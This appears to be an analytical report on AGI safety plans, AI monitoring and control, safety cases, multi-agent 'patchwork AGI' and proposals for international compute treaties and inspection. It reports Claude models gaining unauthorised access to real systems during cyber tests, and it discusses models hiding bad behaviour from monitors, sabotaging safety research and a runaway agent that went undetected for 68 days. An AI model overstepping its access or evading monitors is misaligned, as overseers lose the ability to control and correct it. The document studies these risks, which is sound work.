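Misalignment is harder to prevent because the model itself may be the adversary. It can arise when training rewards the wrong behaviour, or when a model learns a goal that looks right in training but causes it to behave wrongly in new situations. The first line of defence is "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. The aim is for people to judge as well as they would if they understood all of the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think.

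DeepMind's preferred method is debate. Suppose a model drafts a contract several thousand pages long. An expert lawyer would need a long time to check it, but a second copy of the model could point to a few lines that defeat the client's purpose, and a person could check those quickly. In theory, debate lets a judge with little time settle questions with an enormous tree of possible arguments, because the debaters select the one branch worth examining.

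Debate works only if it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. A dishonest debater might offer a long argument with one false step that neither side can locate, and researchers have not solved this problem. Experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results. Debate helped judges when strong human debaters took part, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. In another study, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. A broader study found that debate had no significant advantage over asking the judge, a weaker model, directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. The models in these experiments are far weaker than today's, so the results are weak evidence about whether debate would work now.

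Good oversight of the training examples doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well in other situations. Developers therefore need to search for situations in which it misbehaves, add them to the training data and repeat. Reliable estimates of the model's uncertainty would make this search more efficient.

The second line of defence is designed on the assumption that the first has failed. The developer treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access, recording what it does and passing suspicious actions to stronger monitors. Shah and colleagues warn against carelessly using a monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it.

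These defences can limit the damage a misaligned model does, but they cannot make it try hard at its work. DeepMind eventually expects AI to do most safety research, with each trustworthy model helping to align its successor. A model that sabotaged this research, or did it badly, might never trigger an alarm. The plan's long-term success therefore depends on the first line of defence, even though the second is better understood.

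Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed why a developer needs both alignment and security. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these, and a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, to a failure of operational security and two faults in alignment: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and in the three incidents disclosed in July, a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet.

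Two layers of defence are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If training fails in 10% of cases and monitoring misses 10% of failures, independent layers leave a 1% risk of an undetected failure. If the same problem causes both layers to fail, the risk stays close to 10%.

### What monitors can read

When Shah and colleagues wrote their plan, developers could learn a good deal from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but that source is becoming less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

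The alternative is to read a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic has made progress in translating this activity into text, and it already uses such tools in monitors on its products. But its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also shifted from its original aim of fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult, to work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

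Google DeepMind's own interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. Partial tools can still detect a model misbehaving or help explain an incident afterwards. However, models' written reasoning is becoming less informative before its replacement is ready.

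### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, training records and monitoring data, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must state each assumption so that a red team can attack it. For misuse, the developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the safeguards have withstood serious attempts to defeat them. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument.

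| Argument | Evidence required | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | Failure on well-designed capability tests | Harder to sustain, since models have broken into real systems during tests |
| Supervision: the developer would notice harmful behaviour in time to stop it | Exercises in which a red team makes a model attempt harm | METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring |
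| Incentives: training rewarded the intended goal, so the model pursues it | Training that covered the situations the model will meet | Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to Lindsey |
| Understanding: analysis of the finished model shows that its outputs will be safe | A reliable account of how the model works | Still far off |

In 2025, developers could rely mainly on their models' inability to cause serious harm, although Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop working. Developers would then naturally turn to supervision, but this requires monitors that catch rare and unfamiliar behaviour, and it fails if the monitors are AI models with the same faults as the model they monitor. For now, a credible safety case would have to combine several incomplete arguments, and there is no accepted way to turn them into a single estimate of risk.

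### A government project with a limit on automated research

The DeepMind plan explains how to build a safety case but not who should stop the work if nobody can build one. Shah and colleagues leave out governance, though they call it at least as important as the technical work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a setting where it is clear who should stop the work. In its scenario, the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its control, though the report does not argue that the government should do this.

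Technical teams would have to present a safety case before training a model, after its initial training, before using it internally and before giving it new permissions. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each step by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The report acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

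Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The person who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model could not persuade them to let the run continue.

The two plans differ most over automated research. DeepMind would have AI do more of the safety work so that this work keeps pace with faster development. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much internal models may speed up research, and board-approved limits on how much authority staff give those models. According to the report, if AI made development 30 times as fast, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review.

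AI could do some of that review. If it did a share *a* of the work and development ran *s* times as fast, the hours of review left for people would be *s* × (1 − *a*) times today's. With no more staff, AI would have to do half the review at a speed-up of 2 and about 97% at a speed-up of 30. DeepMind's approach is reasonable if people can check the AI reviewers' work efficiently. Otherwise, review would be faster but its approvals would be unreliable.

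A limit is therefore the safer choice while oversight tools remain weak, but it would be hard to enforce. The report gives no figure for the limit, and even METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up at Anthropic. A single project would remove the pressure from rival American companies, but not the competition with China. It would also give a small group of officials a great deal of power, a danger that Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges but mostly leaves for others to address.

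### AGI made of many agents

Both plans could miss AGI if it did not arrive as a single model. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this a "patchwork AGI". All five researchers are at Google DeepMind, and one, Sébastien Krier, also worked on the company's safety plan.

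In one example, several AI agents produce a financial report together. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first assembles the report. Working this way can save companies money, because a cheap specialist is often good enough for a task that would be expensive to run on the best general model. Common standards that let agents find and instruct one another make such combinations easier.

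A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Its abilities could build up slowly, or improve suddenly when someone introduced better software for dividing up tasks. In the theoretical model in *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), an operator can set off system-wide coordination by improving the routing or communication between agents. The agents themselves don't change, so testing each one separately would give the same results before and after.

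Shah and colleagues noted that if dangerous abilities came from combining components that were each easy to reproduce, a developer could no longer block access by protecting one of them. An attacker could rebuild that component without the protection. This would undermine safeguards on access and weights as well as tests.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of remedies:

1. Agents would do business in a controlled market with monitored links to the outside world. Each would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and tamper-resistant records would show who did what. Agents might have to put down a deposit before taking on risky tasks, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity when it surged.
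2. Every agent would have to meet minimum standards before entering. It would need to resist manipulation by other agents and stop on command, along with any work it had delegated.
3. Overseers would watch the whole network. They would look for groups that solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable, closely connected clusters that might be turning into an "intelligence core".
4. Regulators would assign liability for what groups of agents do, much as the law holds a company responsible for its employees' work. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents, and other rules would keep any one group from accumulating too much computing power.

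The third layer addresses the gap in single-model testing most directly, because it measures what the group of agents can do. If ability grew gradually, overseers could also track a trend instead of using a fixed threshold. But they would need records of interactions between agents belonging to many companies. OpenAI was slow to catch such messages between agents even on its own systems.

The controlled market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so can also spread harm. If agents take too many actions, people cannot approve each one. Safety checks take money and time, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate. Whoever runs the market, or takes control of it, could switch off the protections. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures still need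 development. Agents already work on the open internet, so the market would also have to attract them.

Some of this work would be worthwhile even if the patchwork hypothesis is wrong. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that a single AGI would still operate among weaker agents, institutions and people, and would need rules for those dealings. Companies could start modestly by testing teams of agents as well as individual models, and repeating the tests whenever they change the software that coordinates the agents.

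## Proposals for international monitoring

A national regulator can inspect only the developers under its jurisdiction, so a country that slows its own companies has to trust that other countries are doing the same. An international monitoring body could provide some evidence of whether they are. Proposals range from an observatory that would only issue warnings to a treaty that would permit military strikes on data centres.

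### The Millennium Project and the 2025 report to the UN

The Millennium Project, a futures research group, has worked on the question for several years. Its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* that countries should start work on a treaty early because it might take ten or twenty years, and some experts expected AGI within that time. He wanted continuous audits, since a system that rewrites its own code could pass an annual audit and change the next day. Under his proposal, an AGI that failed an audit would shut itself down, and if it didn't, the treaty would authorise Interpol to freeze it. Interpol has no comparable power now.

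The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) collects answers to 22 questions from 55 experts in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and elsewhere. Some answers came from interviews or written replies and others from public statements, so the study is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion.

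Glenn then chaired an expert panel that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It released its report in May 2025, as described in The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Some news coverage credited the report to the UN itself, but the panel worked for a council of former presidents of the General Assembly, which cannot bind member states. It asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

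- An observatory would track research relevant to AGI and warn member states of dangers.
- A certification system would identify good practice and check that an AGI was secure, honest and under human control.
- A framework convention would set shared goals, with flexible protocols for managing risks and distributing benefits.
- A feasibility study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

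The observatory is the easiest of these proposals to create because it could begin with published information. Certification is the hardest because nobody yet knows how to verify that a highly capable model isn't deceiving its testers.

Little has come of the recommendations. Glenn (2025) writes in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* that the panel submitted its report to the President of the General Assembly and that guests later discussed it at a dinner for the new president, Annalena Baerbock. A year after the report, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn (2026) was still suggesting that member states request the special session. He also proposed a "Committee of the Willing" to carry out the feasibility study.

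In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The panel is the UN body closest to the proposed observatory, but AGI is not its main focus. Glenn quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that it has no working group on AGI. One group studies misalignment, but most members worry more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power. Bengio said that both academics and members with industry ties had resisted discussing more hypothetical dangers.

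### Two designs that limit computing power

In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes caps of 10^27 operations for training an AI system and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The second cap is roughly the full speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A company couldn't avoid the caps by splitting the work among connected models, because Aguirre would count their operations together.

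*Keep the Future Human* proposes, in its appendixes, an accounting rule to prevent developers from hiding computation in an earlier model. If a model is distilled from a larger one, the larger model's training compute counts toward its total. To apply this rule, an inspector would need to know where all the training data came from, which is much harder than counting chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than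 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

| | Aguirre | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10^27 operations | 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for further training of models that predate the treaty |
| Limit on running models | 10^20 operations a second | No fixed figure, but monitored chips may do only permitted work |
| Inspection | Chips report their use to national authorities and a new international agency | Inspectors examine chips, code and training data; suspected sites must admit them within 24 hours |
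| Changing the limits | The agency can lower them as algorithms improve, or raise them if that is safe | The technical body's head can change them at once if delay is a security risk; after 30 days the change needs American and Chinese approval |
| Response to a breach | The authority withholds permission for chips to run; courts can order a halt; countries outside the agreement face export controls | More monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions, with sabotage or military force as a last resort |

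According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so Aguirre's cap is more than ten times what they used. The cap might stop a runaway increase in scale, but Aguirre concedes that a cap alone is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. For AGI, he relies more on licensing and on strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

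The MIRI limit is low enough to stop frontier training, but better training methods could make it ineffective. Scher and colleagues assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations would fit under their limit after about four years. At the more recent estimate of sixfold, it would take about two years and seven months. Their proposal would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. The ban would severely restrict science, but without it the training limit would work for only a few years.

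The draft's inspection rules have a serious weakness because they would let the United States and China each block inspections of its own territory. Any country can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but an executive council, initially consisting of those two countries, must approve it unanimously. Both would still have their intelligence services and the routine monitoring of declared sites, but neither could compel the other to open a hidden site. Letting an independent panel approve inspections would help, though both governments might then refuse to sign.

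The response to a breach is also risky. A suspected violator would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If other measures failed, or in an emergency, a member could attack the facility, and the remaining members would agree not to retaliate. This threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war arms control is meant to prevent.

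### What the nuclear comparison gets right and wrong

Both designs borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

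The agency also estimates how long a country with its factories ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. Plutonium metal takes 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time available to detect a diversion should roughly match this conversion time. Inspectors therefore need to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium.

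For AI, the significant quantity could be the training compute at which regulators can no longer rule out a dangerous model. The conversion time would be how long a hidden cluster needs to perform that many operations:

conversion time = training compute / (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Suppose the dangerous amount of computation is 10^26 operations and each H100 achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If methods improve sixfold a year, the dangerous amount falls to 2.8 × 10^24 operations within two years. The last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a cluster of each size.

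| Hidden H100s | Time needed now | Time needed two years later | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 19 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 8 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 80 days | Unclear |
| 16 | 495 years | 14 years | Likely to be hard |

Monitoring looks feasible at first, because any cluster small enough to hide would need years to finish. Two years later, a group with 10,000 chips would need about as long as the IAEA allows for plutonium metal, and one with 1,000 chips might finish undetected in under three months. Faster chips, which the calculation ignores, would shorten these times. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep lowering the amount of computing power it treats as a significant quantity, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is today.

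The starting figure would also be a guess, because no theory links 10^26 operations to a particular danger in the way that physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set their limit low as a precaution, but a low limit makes false alarms more likely and more damaging.

AI chips have far more legitimate uses than separated plutonium. The same cluster can run a chatbot and train its successor on the same day, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Nuclear inspectors can often learn a great deal by weighing, counting and sealing material, whereas AI inspectors might have to examine trade secrets, customers' data or military work.

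The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for finished models. Stealing plutonium shrinks the stock, so inspectors can check what remains against the records, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The MIRI draft lets officials search vehicles leaving a suspected site before an inspection, but someone could send the weights over a network. The recipient wouldn't need to repeat the training, so the conversion time for a stolen model could be close to zero. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The draft can limit further training of those models, but it can't recall the published weights.

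As Aguirre points out, one advantage of chips over nuclear material is that manufacturers can build locks and meters into them, which is impossible with uranium.

Even with good measurements, nuclear inspection has not stopped every country from building nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built them despite sanctions, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Nuclear arms control can still be worthwhile after a few failures, but if MIRI is right that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, its proposed treaty would have to work without any.

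### How inspectors could verify an agreement

The most mature method is to track chips from the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Two or three companies dominate the memory market. Inspectors could follow each new chip to a declared data centre and require notice before anyone moved it. China's growing domestic industry would need the same monitoring.

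Chips already in use are harder to trace. Governments would have to combine sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Smaller clusters would take longer, and a government that wanted to hide some could obstruct the search.

Site inspection has decades of precedent at missile factories and nuclear plants. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals. At a data centre, inspectors could count chips and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check the stated results. With these methods, it is much easier to confirm that chips are switched off than to establish what running chips are doing.

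One promising method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less reliable, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, similar to what it does for customers. Research into training across distant clusters could weaken the distinction further, which is one reason the draft would ban such research.

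Hardware features are the least mature option but potentially the least intrusive. A chip could prove its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of work until an authority renewed its licence. It could also produce a cryptographic record showing which code and data a developer used in training. Inspectors could then check compliance without reading the model or its data.

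Aguirre and MIRI disagree about how soon controls on chips could work. Aguirre writes that existing chips have the hardware for a first version, and that companies could add many of the controls through software updates. Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect current chips to have flaws that their owners could exploit. They cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state, though less secure versions would be possible in months. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress. The two views are compatible if the first version only has to deter companies. A treaty between rival powers needs the more secure version, and inspectors need physical access until that version exists.

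### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than either design requires. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Earlier talks had failed, but Singer thought this attempt could be different (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026).

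In September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of talks by the end of November. Officials had already discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", using its new name for AI, while China's State Council said it was for "AI incidents". The passages quoted in that article do not define either term.

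A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but only after someone has noticed the agent. In the Hugging Face case, American officials would have had little to report to Beijing for most of the 68 days before OpenAI's monitors raised an alert.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, prefer regular technical exchanges to arms-control negotiations because they think trust has to come first. Such exchanges are a realistic aim for 2026, and engineers from both countries could at least agree on what to report. But exchanges do not let either side detect cheating, so they cannot support a limit on training.

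China's leaders have expressed more concern about losing control of AI than Trump has. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said during the visit that the technology must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (November 2026), an essay from the Communist Party journal Qiushi, went further and warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements may be sincere, but China would also gain from a limit that held back American companies while they were ahead. China's willingness to admit foreign inspectors would be better evidence of its sincerity.

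The United States is the larger obstacle for now. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations..." (November 2026). His science adviser had already spoken at the UN against new international bodies. The United States has most of the frontier developers, so no agreement to limit frontier training can work without it.

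Britain is seeking agreement on AI through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under which people would always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had warned him that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

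Burnham wants international agreement before a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Britain could end up waiting for a weak agreement, because G20 agreements are usually political promises. A British law on incident reporting would give other countries a working example to copy.

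### Starting before anyone can define AGI

Supporters of an early start can point to how long treaties take. The United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years negotiating START I, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and it took effect three years after they signed it. If negotiations on an AGI treaty began in 2027 and took as long, the treaty would take effect in 2039. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of AGI by then at about 20%. If Hassabis's forecast is right, the treaty would take effect about a decade after AGI arrives.

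Monitoring also becomes harder the longer it is delayed, because chips spread, hidden facilities become more likely, and smaller clusters become dangerous. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive.

The argument against building an institution now is that its founders would not know what it was for. For example, the Millennium Project's 2023 study defined AGI as able to edit its own code. By May 2026, Glenn had reserved that ability for "Mid AGI", two to five years away, and noted that some people thought "Early AGI" had already arrived. An agency founded in 2023 to certify AGI might have spent its first three years debating which systems it covered.

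An institution could also keep using the wrong measurement. Staff who had spent years counting chips might resist evidence that compute no longer mattered, and governments that had invested in the system might support them. Aguirre accepts that regulators might eventually have to replace compute limits with rules based on capability or risk. Inspection powers could also help an authoritarian government monitor researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power even more.

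These objections are much stronger against a treaty backed by force than against an observatory. A register of large clusters, a common form for reporting incidents and shared research on tamper-resistant chips would all be useful whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2060, and none requires defining AGI. Scher and colleagues would themselves start with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions in stages. Nuclear monitoring grew in a similar way. Countries agreed the IAEA's statute in 1956, fourteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force.
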